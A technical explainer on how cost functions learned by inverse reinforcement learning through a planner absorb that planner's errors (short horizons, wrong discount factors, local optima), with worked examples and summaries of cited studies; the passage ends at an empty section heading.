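# Learned cost functions that encode the errors of the planner they were trained through

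## Learning a cost by running a planner and comparing its output with demonstrations

A cost function scores states and actions, with lower scores being better. Self-driving cars, robots and industrial controllers use these scores through a planner, a procedure that takes a cost function and a model of the world and returns actions whose total cost is low. (Much of the literature uses a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed.) Writing a good cost function by hand is slow. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) pointed out in *Maximum Margin Planning* that the designer of an outdoor robot often knows quite clearly how the robot should drive, but has far more trouble finding the numbers that make a planner drive that way.

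Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) replaces hand-tuning by inferring a cost or reward function from the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator (a person or another controller). Many IRL methods run a planner during learning and adjust the cost until the planner's output resembles the demonstrator's behaviour. But the planner may plan only a few seconds ahead, stop at the first decent plan, or use a wrong model of the road, and the learned cost can then include a correction for that failing. Absorbed error is the part of a learned cost that only offsets a failing of the training planner. A cost that contains it works well with that planner but may work badly with another, even a better one.

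In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used recorded trips to learn how drivers choose routes. They collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They matched the records to a map of more than 300,000 road segments and cut them into about 13,000 trips. Their model described a route by 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and learned a weight for each. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared on average 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that picks the fastest route. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues also predicted drivers' next turns and unknown destinations from such records.

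A route planner can add up cost all the way to the destination. A planner that sets steering and speed many times a second usually cannot, so it adds up cost only over a limited number of future steps, called its horizon. The standard method is model-predictive control (MPC), which plans over a short horizon, carries out the first action, then plans again from the car's new state. The total cost has two parts: a stage cost for each step, and a terminal cost on the last planned state, which represents all the cost after the horizon. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control* (East, Gallieri and colleagues, 2020) computes the terminal cost from an equation of control theory. Within a certain range of starting states, this makes the short plan also the best plan over an infinite horizon, but nobody has an equivalent formula for city traffic.

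### The training loop

Write $c_\theta$ for a cost with adjustable numbers $\theta$, $P$ for the planner and $D$ for the demonstrations. Training then runs as follows.

1. Propose a cost $c_\theta$, for instance with every weight at zero.
2. Run the planner on it to get a plan, $P(c_\theta)$.
3. Compare the plan with $D$ by some measure of mismatch, the loss $L$.
4. Change $\theta$ to reduce the loss, and return to step 2.

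In the experiments of Ratliff and colleagues, the planner was A*, a standard search for the lowest-cost path across a map, and the update compared how much of each terrain the planned and demonstrated paths crossed. If the planned path crosses more grass than the demonstrated one, the update raises the cost of grass. During training, the planner runs on a modified map where straying from the demonstration has a lower cost than the current weights give it, so the demonstrated path has to beat the alternatives by a margin. A* also needs every step to have a positive cost. One way to ensure this is to set any negative weight to zero after an update. The planner's requirement then visibly shapes the learned cost, because no terrain can have a negative cost, however much the demonstrator liked it.

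They also tried learning a cost map without running the planner during training. A trainer who knew the planner well labelled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost, and a regression was fitted to those labels. The resulting map looked right, but A* planned markedly worse routes on it than on the map learned with the planner in the loop. This was one comparison on one kind of terrain, and the labels may have been badly scaled. Still, the result is consistent with the loop's objective, which depends on the route the planner produces and doesn't reward a map for looking sensible.

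The main variants differ in how they compare plans with demonstrations and how they update the cost. Maximum-margin planning, the method just described, looks for a cost function that gives the demonstrated plan a lower cost than each alternative, by a margin that grows with the alternative's mismatch with the demonstration. Maximum-entropy IRL, the method behind the taxi study, assumes the demonstrator picks a route with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$ and changes the weights until the expected counts of features such as left turns and motorway miles equal the demonstrated ones. Differentiable planners, including differentiable MPC, supply the derivative of the plan with respect to the cost, so ordinary gradient descent can do step 4.

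Amos and colleagues showed in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) how to compute that derivative efficiently. An MPC solver replaces a hard problem with a simple quadratic one around its current plan, solves that, and repeats until the plan stops changing, which means it has reached a fixed point. One more quadratic solve at that point gives the derivative, however many repetitions came before. If the solver stops before reaching a fixed point, the derivative is usually wrong. The loss in their experiments was the squared difference between the expert's planned actions and the learner's. The expert was itself an MPC controller, and they recovered its true cost in many cases on two simple benchmarks, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart.

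Recent papers use this technique. *TurboMPC* (2026) recovers 18 cost weights from demonstrations of a humanoid robot keeping its balance. The expert and the learner plan with the same simplified model of the robot's body. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) trains a network to adapt an MPC controller's cost parameters to the context, and backpropagates the imitation loss through the solver. Some learned driving costs are trained without running a planner. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), for example, trains a cost directly to rank the car's possible motions, using expert behaviour, collision risk and departures from the road.

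### What a good fit establishes

Training minimises

$$L(P(c_\theta), D).$$

The cost enters this expression only through the planner, so any two costs that $P$ turns into the same plan have the same loss. Matching the plan is enough for imitation, but not for using the cost elsewhere. Ratliff and colleagues said they aimed to mimic behaviour and were "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a sequential decision problem). *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites an old argument from economics that predicting what people will do after conditions change requires knowing the rewards they actually face, not just rewards that reproduce their present behaviour.

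Suppose the demonstrator's behaviour serves a true objective $c^*$, known in simulations and unknown for people. Let $J^*(\pi)$ be the total cost under $c^*$ of really carrying out the plan $\pi$, and let $P'$ be a second planner, with a different horizon, search budget, model or algorithm. The regret of using the learned cost with $P'$ is

$$J^*(P'(c_\theta)) - \min_\pi J^*(\pi) = [J^*(P'(c_\theta)) - J^*(P'(c^*))] + [J^*(P'(c^*)) - \min_\pi J^*(\pi)].$$

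The second bracket is what $P'$ would lose even with the true objective. The first bracket is the loss due to the learned cost, and a small training loss does not bound it. When $P'$ is the training planner, the first bracket can be negative, because a weak planner may drive better on a cost that corrects for its weaknesses than on the true one. Engineers who keep horizons short to save computation sometimes seek this benefit on purpose.

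### Ambiguity, coverage and absorbed error

A learned cost can fail with a new planner for reasons unrelated to the old planner's errors. One reason is ambiguity, because many costs explain the same behaviour. If every action costs zero, every plan is optimal, including the demonstrated one. Doubling all costs doesn't change which plan is best. Correlated features also create ambiguity in practice. Suppose that in the city where the trips were recorded, every motorway is fast and every other road is slow. A function that assigns lower cost to motorways then fits the trips as well as one that assigns lower cost to fast roads, but the two would treat a congested motorway in another city differently.

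A less obvious member of the family is potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and add to the reward of each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. For the car, $\Phi$ might be minus the distance to the destination, so that $R'$ includes a bonus for progress. Over a plan of $N$ steps, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. The starting state $s_0$ is the same for all plans, and with $\gamma$ below 1 the other term shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows, so a planner with an unlimited horizon ranks all plans as before. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves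 the optimal policy, and that any other change to the reward, except positive rescaling, may change that policy unless one assumes more about the environment. If the planner stops after a few steps, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not shrink away and acts as a terminal cost.

How large is the family? Cao and colleagues answered this for demonstrators who choose somewhat at random, favouring better actions. Take a demonstrator's policy $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of each action in each state, and any function $v$ of the state whatever. Exactly one reward then makes that policy optimal and gives the states the long-run values $v$:

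$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

$T$ gives the probability of reaching each next state, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of randomness. Counting the unknowns confirms the result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknown numbers but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, so $n$ stay free. This happens because a choice reveals only the sum of an action's immediate reward and the rewards it leads to later. For example, a driver may take a motorway ramp because they like ramps or because they like what comes after them.

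It does no harm that several costs fit the demonstrations if they all lead to the same result in use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalised this condition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For a change of planner from $P$ to $P'$, it requires that $P'(c_1) = P'(c_2)$ whenever $P(c_1) = P(c_2)$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the usual models of demonstrators meet the condition when the learned reward is used in its training environment. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), no guarantee can cover arbitrary new dynamics or discount factors, but new starting states are no problem. One reason may be that the formula above contains $T$, so a reward that matches the true one under the training dynamics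 need not match it under new ones.

More varied demonstrations narrow the family of rewards that fit them. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations from two experts with the same reward but different discount factors, or sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from two such experts transfers to any dynamics, and conditions under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to small changes in dynamics.

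Poor coverage is a simpler problem. If the recorded trips never touch the grass verge and the training planner considers only paths along the lanes, training never tests the cost of the verge. That cost keeps its initial value or takes whatever value the network extrapolates. If the car is later given a planner that searches all open ground, it may cut a corner over the grass. Even the taxi study had this limitation, because Ziebart and colleagues saved computing time by comparing each demonstrated route only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes. The risk was probably small because the whole map shared 22 weights. A neural network that scores each place separately can much more easily be wrong where nobody drove.

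Absorbed error differs from both in one respect: the true objective does not fit the demonstrations. Let $P_D$ be the demonstrator's own way of planning (imperfect too, if the demonstrator is human), so that $D = P_D(c^*)$. If the training planner works the same way, $c^*$ fits perfectly, and the only worry is that other costs fit as well. If it works differently, $P(c^*)$ may miss the demonstrations, and then some other cost can do better:

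$$L(P(c_\theta), D) < L(P(c^*), D), \quad\text{although}\quad L(P_D(c^*), D) = 0.$$

Training that started at $c^*$ would move away from it. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help, because they only make the estimate of the same wrong cost more precise.

Suppose drivers care only about travel time, and every left turn in their city adds a 20-second wait that the training planner's model omits. Not counting the wait, a left turn would save 10 seconds on trip 1 and 30 seconds on trip 2. The driver avoids it on trip 1 and takes it on trip 2. The planner can match both choices only if the learned cost adds a left-turn penalty of more than 10 and less than 30 seconds. Suppose training settles on 20 seconds.

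| Route | True time (s) | Training planner, no penalty | Training planner, penalty 20 | Planner with correct waits, penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1, left turn | 320 | 300 | 320 | 340 |
| Trip 1, no left turn | 310 | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| Trip 2, left turn | 320 | 300 | 320 | 340 |
| Trip 2, no left turn | 330 | 330 | 330 | 330 |

With the penalty, the training planner reproduces both trips. Suppose an engineer then replaces it with a planner whose model includes the wait. The new planner counts the same 20 seconds twice, so it rejects the left turn on trip 2 and loses 10 seconds, which is its regret. With the true objective, it would have chosen correctly on both trips. A different penalty would not have helped, because every penalty that fits the demonstrations is above 10 seconds, and any penalty above 10 seconds makes the new planner choose wrongly on trip 2.

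Amos and colleagues saw a similar effect in a pendulum experiment, but the correction went into the model of the world rather than the cost. The expert's pendulum was subject to damping and wind, and the learner's model had no terms for either. Fitting the model to the expert's actions gave better imitation than fitting it to observed motion, but slightly worse predictions of the next state. Skalse and Abate proved that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how often errors near that size occur in practice. Some corrections are also harmless when the cost is reused, because a correction in the form of a shaping term doesn't change the choices of a planner without a horizon limit.

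A second environment can sometimes reveal planner errors that the learned cost has absorbed. In a city where left turns add 60 seconds, drivers will refuse a turn that saves 50 seconds of driving, and the training planner can match them only with a penalty above 50. No single penalty then fits both cities, which suggests that the planner is leaving something out. A cost function flexible enough to learn a separate penalty for each city would fit both and hide the error.

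## How a short planning horizon changes the learned cost

A car that plans three seconds ahead gives the same score to a lane that ends in five seconds and a lane that continues, but a human driver changes lanes early. The planner cannot match the driver using the true objective, so training has to find a different cost function that penalizes the ending lane within the first three seconds. This added penalty encodes the error caused by the short horizon, and its size depends on the horizon's length.

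Most of the theory is written in rewards instead of costs. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward available from state $s$ onwards. A plan of $H$ steps, followed by the best possible continuation, is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma^H V^*(s_H).$$

A planner with horizon $H$ and no terminal value adds up only the costs of the next $H$ steps. If the demonstrator also considered later costs, training can account for them by adding a terminal value to the last planned state or by changing the costs of those $H$ steps. Either method can reproduce the demonstrations at horizon $H$, but the two can produce very different behavior when the horizon changes.

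### Terminal values and shaped rewards

Chess programs have long used terminal values: they stop searching after some number of moves and score the position reached. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved that this is equivalent to one particular change in the step rewards. Take any function $L$ of the state. One planner keeps the true rewards and adds $\gamma^H L(s_H)$ at the end. Another has no terminal value and uses rewards shaped with $L$ as the potential. The second planner's total is

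$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^t L(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t L(s_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R + \gamma^H L(s_H) - L(s_0).$$

The terms in between cancel, as they do for any shaping term, leaving the first planner's total minus the constant $L(s_0)$. The two planners therefore rank all plans the same way. If $L$ equals $V^*$, the model is correct, and the search within the horizon is complete, this ranking also matches that of a planner with an unlimited horizon.

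Therefore, if a planner's only fault is a short horizon, no reward can do better than the best terminal value. A shaping term is always enough to correct for the horizon.

A learned cost usually has more freedom than a shaping term. In their Theorem 1, Sorg and colleagues compare two plans that start in state $s_1$ and reach $s_3$ two steps later, one through $s_2$ and the other through $s_4$. Neither plan earns any true reward. Every shaping term gives both plans the same total, $-L(s_1) + \gamma^2 L(s_3)$, because the total depends only on the first and last states. An unrestricted reward can favor the plan that passes through $s_2$. Unrestricted rewards can therefore express every ranking that terminal values can, as well as rankings that depend on the path.

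This extra freedom is useful when the planner has other faults as well. The experiments used random 5×5 mazes with eight pits, where falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start and every move had a 20% chance of failing. The planner sampled only two possible outcomes of each action, so its estimates were noisy at every level of the search. Unrestricted rewards tuned to this planner brought it close to optimal behaviour at every depth tested and performed better than terminal values at each. Terminal values could do little about noise that arose before the last planned state. Even with exactly $V^*$ as the terminal value, planning one step ahead worked better than planning three, because $V^*$ had already removed the horizon error and the additional steps only added noise. Unrestricted rewards also performed better with UCT, a search method that samples whole trajectories, in a version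 of the maze where moves never failed.

### Counting the future twice

A learned cost that compensates for a short planning horizon can cause errors when the horizon grows. Suppose, without discounting, that option A gives a reward of 1 on the first step, B gives 0, 0 and then 3, and C gives 4 on the first step. The correct order is C, B, A, but a one-step planner scores B at 0 and ranks it last. A demonstrator who looks further ahead prefers B to A and C to B. Adding a bonus of 3 to B's first step lets the one-step planner match both choices and gives B its correct value. A three-step planner would count both the bonus and the later reward, score B at 6, and wrongly rank it above C.

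With a horizon of three steps, the planner collects the bonus and then also the real reward of 3. B now scores 6 and wrongly beats C.

| Horizon | A | C | B, true rewards | B, bonus of 3 on first step | B, shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The last column uses a shaping term with potentials of 3, 3 and 0 after B's three steps, and 0 at the start and after A or C. The shaped rewards along B are $0+3-0=3$, $0+3-3=0$ and $3+0-3=0$. B scores 3 at every horizon because the shaping term adds 3 at the first step and subtracts it at the third, when the real reward arrives.

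Choosing a different bonus would not help. Any first-step bonus between 1 and 4 reproduces the demonstrator's choices at horizon one, but the three-step planner then scores B at 3 plus the bonus, which is always above 4. An unrestricted correction like this one can count future reward twice. With a shaped correction, the potentials after B's first and second steps cancel from the three-step total, so errors in them do no harm at that horizon. At horizon two, B's score is the potential after its second step. If the demonstrations never constrained that potential and it is still at its initial value of zero, the two-step planner prefers A. A shaped correction therefore still works at a longer horizon if the planner now reaches the actual reward, or if the potential is correct at the state where planning now stops.

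Both corrections in this example have the same training loss, because both give B's first step a reward of 3 and the one-step planner uses only the first step's reward. Training may find either one, depending on the form of the cost function and whether the demonstrations include choices made partway along B.

An exact conversion between horizons does exist. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, consider an agent without any lookahead that simply picks the action with the highest score $C(s,a)$. A planner with an unlimited horizon makes the same choices if its reward is

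$$R(s,a) = C(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}C(s',a').$$

If the scores along B are 3, 3 and 3, the formula gives $3-3=0$, $3-3=0$ and $3-0=3$, which are the original rewards. The subtraction removes the future reward already included in each score. But it requires a model of the world and correct scores in states that the demonstrations may not have covered. Passing the learned reward directly to a deeper planner skips this subtraction.

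Rewards learned from demonstrations do take this form. MacGlashan and Littman (2015), in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, point out that a one-step planner can reproduce an expert's behaviour if its reward has the shape of the expert's value function. On option B, such a reward would give 3 at each of the three steps, which a three-step planner would add up to 9. They also fitted rewards through planners with several horizons on a 30×30 grid. The expert's reward was 1 on the blue goal cell, −10 on red, green or purple cells, and 0 elsewhere. The reward learned at horizon 6 had none of these jumps and sloped fairly smoothly towards the goal, as the expert's value function did. Part of the slope may come from the features, because the short-horizon rewards could use distances to the nearest cell of each colour, while the reward for horizon 45 could use only the colour of the agent's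 own cell.

MacGlashan and Littman learned a reward at each horizon from four demonstrations, then tested it with the same horizon on two new starting positions and one new goal position. At horizon 45, the agent reached the goal every time without hitting an obstacle. It hit one or two obstacles per run at horizon 6 and two or three at horizon 1, and at horizon 0 it never reached the goal. With only three test runs per horizon, these counts are rough, but they suggest that a reward that encodes part of the planning transfers less well to a new layout, because its slope was learned for the old one.

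### How much an altered reward can gain

How useful is it for a reward to make up for a short horizon? A clean measurement needs a known true objective, and the optimal reward problem provides one. A designer has an objective reward $R_O$ and an agent $G$ with some limitation, and may give the agent any reward $R$ to plan with. The best choice is

$$R^* = \arg\max_R\; \mathbb{E}\left[U_{R_O}(h)\mid G(R), M\right],$$

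where $h$ is the history that results when the agent plans with $R$ in the environment $M$, and $U_{R_O}(h)$ is the objective reward it collects for the designer. There are no demonstrations here. As in inverse reinforcement learning, though, the reward matters only through what the planner does with it, so the solution depends on the planner's limits.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, solved this problem approximately for a simulated bird that looks for worms on a 3×3 grid whose three rows are dead-end corridors. Eating a worm earns an objective reward of 1, and a new worm then appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. From some positions the bird has to plan eight steps ahead to find the worm. A shallower planner often scores every action zero and then moves at random.

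The altered reward combined a term for eating with a recency bonus, $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best weights on these two parts, then measured the worms eaten over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials. The altered reward made no difference at depth 0, because an agent that does no planning ignores its reward, or from depth 8 onwards, because the true reward already produced optimal behaviour. It helped a great deal at the depths between, and in some cases the bird did at least as well as a bird that used the true reward and planned two steps deeper. The bonus made the bird search the corridors systematically when no worm was within its planning horizon.

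These results show the benefit of tuning the reward to the depth at which the agent uses it. The experiment does not test a reward tuned at depth 4 then used at depth 8. At depth 8 the bird no longer needs to search, so a strong recency bonus could distract it but not help.

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* adjusted the reward by gradient steps while the bird foraged. With a separate reward parameter for every observation and action, the bird performed optimally at all planning depths from 0 to 6, so a reward with enough parameters could replace planning altogether. With the more compact recency reward, the bird fell short of the optimum at depths below 3 but reached it faster at depths 3 to 5. For learned costs, this means that the most flexible function helps a weak planner most but also has the most room to store plans as though they were preferences.

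### Fitting with the wrong discount factor

A discount factor that is too small shortens the horizon gradually. With a factor of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 12% of its value, and with 0.99 for about 82%. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended a known description of the rewards that fit an expert to cases where the learner uses a discount factor $\hat\gamma$ that may differ from the expert's factor $\gamma_0$. A reward is compatible with the expert's policy $\pi_E$ under $\hat\gamma$ exactly when it has the form

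$$\hat R(s,a) = V(s) - \hat\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s') - \zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi_E(a|s)=0].$$

Here $P$ gives the transition probabilities and $\zeta$ is any nonnegative function. As in Cao and colleagues' formula, the long-run values $V$ can be any function of the state. Each action the expert avoids is worth $\zeta(s,a)$ less than $V(s)$.

The set is never empty, so the expert's behaviour alone cannot show that the discount factor is wrong. To see what the wrong factor does, take the $V$ and $\zeta$ that give the true reward $R_0$ under $\gamma_0$, and put them into the formula with $\hat\gamma$ instead. The result differs from the true reward by

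$$\hat R(s,a) - R_0(s,a) = (\gamma_0-\hat\gamma)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s').$$

The added term is a bonus for moving to states with good prospects, which replaces the part of the future that the smaller discount factor discards. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the bonuses for two next states with values of 50 and 40 differ by 0.9. If the true reward for a single step is at most 1, the bonus matters about as much as the true reward. A planner that uses the learned reward with a factor of 0.99 counts that part of the future twice. Other rewards that explain the expert's choices equally well may be closer to the true reward or further from it.

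Reward shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged under one discount factor can change it under another. A shaping term built for $\hat\gamma$ is $\hat\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Under $\gamma_0$ it equals a proper shaping term plus a remainder, $-(\gamma_0-\hat\gamma)\Phi(s')$. Because $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh the true reward even when the two factors are almost equal. This helps explain a worst-case theorem in Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which shows that a slightly wrong discount factor can make the learned reward nearly orthogonal to the true one. The theorem covers every model of the demonstrator whose predictions are unaffected by shaping. A cost function with a few bounded weights has much less room for such an error.

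Demonstrations from several experts narrow the choice of reward, but Cao and colleagues' result for two experts assumes that the learner knows their discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the assumed factors are wrong. For maximum-entropy methods, either no reward reproduces the behavior of all the experts, or exactly one does (up to a constant) and it may not be the true one. Finding no reward is better, because it shows that something is wrong. In their experiments with more than two experts, a reward could be fitted for only a small range of discount factors, so most wrong assumptions were detectable. Some methods learn the horizon together with the reward, including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which lets the planning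 depth vary from state to state.

### Why a shorter horizon can help when data are scarce

If a wrong horizon distorts the reward, the true one would seem to be the best choice for training. Xu and colleagues found that it often isn't when there are few demonstrations. They bound how much worse the learned policy can do than the expert's, when both are judged by the true reward and discount factor. With $N$ demonstrated state-action pairs, rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

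$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S||\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}.$$

The expression with the square root is the error from limited data, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of different policies that can be optimal under $\hat\gamma$. With a longer horizon, more policies can be optimal, so more of them remain consistent with a few demonstrations and overfitting becomes easier. The other expression is the error from planning with too short a horizon, and it vanishes as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. Balancing the two errors calls for an intermediate discount factor, and a higher one as $N$ grows.

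The bound is more useful for showing the direction of the effect than its size. With $\gamma_0=0.99$ and $\hat\gamma=0.9$, the horizon error alone is $90R_{\max}$, while the most any policy can lose is $100R_{\max}$. The overfitting argument also depends on Xu and colleagues' assumption that training can choose only from a limited set of rewards. They need this assumption because, with arbitrary rewards, any policy can be optimal at any discount factor. A very flexible cost function could therefore overfit at a short horizon too.

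The experiments used two IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid task, all with a true discount factor of 0.99, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. The best discount factor was below 0.99 for every amount of data. As the data increased, it first dropped sharply and then rose slowly. The slow rise agrees with the bound but the initial drop does not, though a discount factor chosen by cross-validation on a handful of examples will be erratic.

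The bound and the experiments are about a policy that plans with $\hat R$ and $\hat\gamma$ together. They support a short horizon for imitation, where the same planner will be used afterwards. They give no reason to expect that the reward learned with $\hat\gamma$ will work with $\gamma_0$, and the bonus derived above is a reason to doubt it.

### Compressing a long-horizon controller into a short one

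Some engineers deliberately train a cost to compensate for a short horizon, which saves computing time. In *ZipMPC*, Rickenbach, Lahoud and colleagues (2025) trained a short-horizon controller for a miniature racing car to imitate a long-horizon one. The long-horizon controller used a hand-written cost that rewards progress and penalises, among other things, distance from the centre line. A neural network took the car's state and the curvature of the track over the long horizon, and output cost weights for the short-horizon controller. They trained the network by comparing the first few steps of the two controllers' plans and passing the error back through the short-horizon solver.

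The two controllers used the same model of the car and the same starting cost, so the learned changes mainly correct for the horizon. The table gives average lap times in seconds on the training track, with planning steps of 0.03 seconds.

| Car model | Short and long horizon (steps) | Short, hand-written cost | Short, learned cost | Long, hand-written cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple steering model | 5 and 25 | 9.10 | 8.39 | 8.29 |
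| Model with tyre forces | 6 and 45 | never finished | 12.82 | 9.89 |
| Model with tyre forces | 12 and 45 | 20.36 | 12.82 | 9.89 |

With a six-step horizon, the car using the learned cost completed at least 80% of its attempts. With the simple model, the hand-written cost needed a horizon of about 15 steps to match the learned cost at 5. When the model included tyre forces, the learned cost at 12 steps performed about as well as the hand-written cost at twice that horizon. The short-horizon solver took 133 milliseconds per decision, compared with 704 for the 45-step version.

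The hand-written cost treats deviations to the left and right of the centre line alike, but the learned cost adds a term that pushes the car to one side. The term's weight is positive in right-hand bends and negative in left-hand ones, and it closely follows the average curvature ahead. Nobody wanted the car to prefer one side of the track, but the term makes a five-step planner position the car for a bend whose later part lies beyond its horizon. When Rickenbach and colleagues withheld the curvature from the network, imitation got worse, most of all at the shortest horizons.

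This correction carried over to new tracks as long as the planner stayed the same. With the simple model, the learned cost closed nearly all of the gap between the short and long horizons on two tracks not used in training. With tyre forces and 12 steps, it closed about 70% of the gap on the training track but only about a third on one of the new ones. The correction does not carry over directly to a longer horizon, because the network returns separate weights for each planned step and has none for the added steps. If an engineer repeated the last step's weights to fill them in, the longer planner would already prepare for the bend by itself, and the sideways term would push it further.

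Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, put more of the correction in the cost at the end of the plan. They recorded a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot's own walking, without using an expert, and computed the discounted long-run cost that followed each moment. They then adjusted the controller's cost so that its short-horizon total, along the same recorded actions, matched that long-run cost. The discount factor was 0.985, so costs well over 50 steps away still mattered. A short plan has to account for these later costs too, and the weights of the terminal cost grew significantly during training.

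The learned controller recovered from pushes somewhat better than the hand-tuned one with the same horizon. Over six trials, the average time to settle fell from 0.053 to 0.037 seconds and the largest error after a push fell by 4.8%. Overall tracking error improved by only 1.3%, about as much as it varied between trials. The training corrected for more than the short horizon, since Cai and colleagues also let it adjust the robot model, and it raised the weights on joint torque and slightly lowered those on following the planned foot path. If an engineer later lengthened the horizon, the larger terminal cost would still apply only once, to the new last state, but the altered torque and foot weights would apply at every added step, including any part of the change that had only compensated for the short horizon.

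## How local optima, few iterations and unconverged sampling change the learned cost

A planner can miss the best plan within its horizon, and a longer horizon does not fix this. A plan for a car is a sequence of steering and speed commands that vary continuously, so no planner can try every combination. Many MPC systems therefore use a trajectory optimiser. It starts with a plan, such as driving straight on, computes how the total cost would change if each command changed slightly, and shifts all the commands a little in the direction that lowers the cost. It repeats this until no small change lowers the cost or it reaches its limit of $K$ steps.

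The optimiser finds at best a local optimum, a plan with a lower cost than similar plans. Suppose a lorry has stopped in the middle of a wide road. The car can pass on either side, but every plan in between hits the lorry. An optimiser that starts with a plan to pass on the left cannot reach a plan to pass on the right by small improvements, even if passing on the right has a much lower cost.

### A perfect fit with a deeper valley elsewhere

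Shrink the plan to a single number $x$. The demonstrator chooses $x=2$, the solver always starts at $x=0$, and training has arrived at the cost

$$c(x)=\frac{x^4}{4}+\frac{4x^3}{3}-\frac{7x^2}{2}-10x, \qquad c'(x)=(x-2)(x+1)(x+5).$$

The slope is −10 at the start, so the solver moves right. The slope stays negative until $x=2$, where it reaches zero, and is positive beyond that. With small steps, the solver settles at 2. The demonstrator also chose 2, so the training loss is zero.

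| $x$ | $c(x)$ | Position |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −47.9 | Bottom of the deeper valley |
| −1 | 5.4 | Top of the hill between the valleys |
| 0 | 0 | Solver's starting point |
| 2 | −19.3 | Demonstrated choice |

A planner that searches the whole line goes to −5. So does the same local solver if it starts left of −1.

Nothing in training removes the left valley, because the solver only ever visits the stretch from 0 to 2. Any cost that slopes down along that stretch and up just beyond it has the same loss. The derivative that a differentiable planner passes back contains no warning either. Once the solver has converged to a point $x^*$, the effect of a cost parameter $\theta$ on the plan is

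$$\frac{dx^*}{d\theta}=-\frac{\partial^2 c/\partial x\,\partial\theta}{\partial^2 c/\partial x^2},$$

with both second derivatives taken at $x^*$, and the shape of the cost around −5 does not enter. Had the training planner been an exhaustive search, like the A* planner in the maximum-margin experiments, it would have returned −5 straight away, and training would have raised the cost there.

The learned cost did not need the left valley to fit the training data. If the true objective is $(x-2)^2$, the solver reaches 2 on that too, so this is a coverage problem, and the local solver limits the coverage.

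A local solver can also cause absorbed error. Suppose $c$ is now the true objective, and the demonstrator can survey the whole line and chooses −5. The solver still ends at 2 under the true objective, so it doesn't reproduce the demonstration. To bring the solver from 0 to −5, training has to find a cost that slopes down all the way, such as $(x+5)^2/2$, which has no hill at −1. If the hill stands for a collision, the learned cost is now lower at the collision than at the starting plan. The training loss is still zero, because the solver only passes through the collision on its way to −5. But if roadworks later close everything to the left of −1, the planner stops at −1, on top of the true hill, whereas it would have stopped at 2 under the true objective.

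### Stopping after a fixed number of steps

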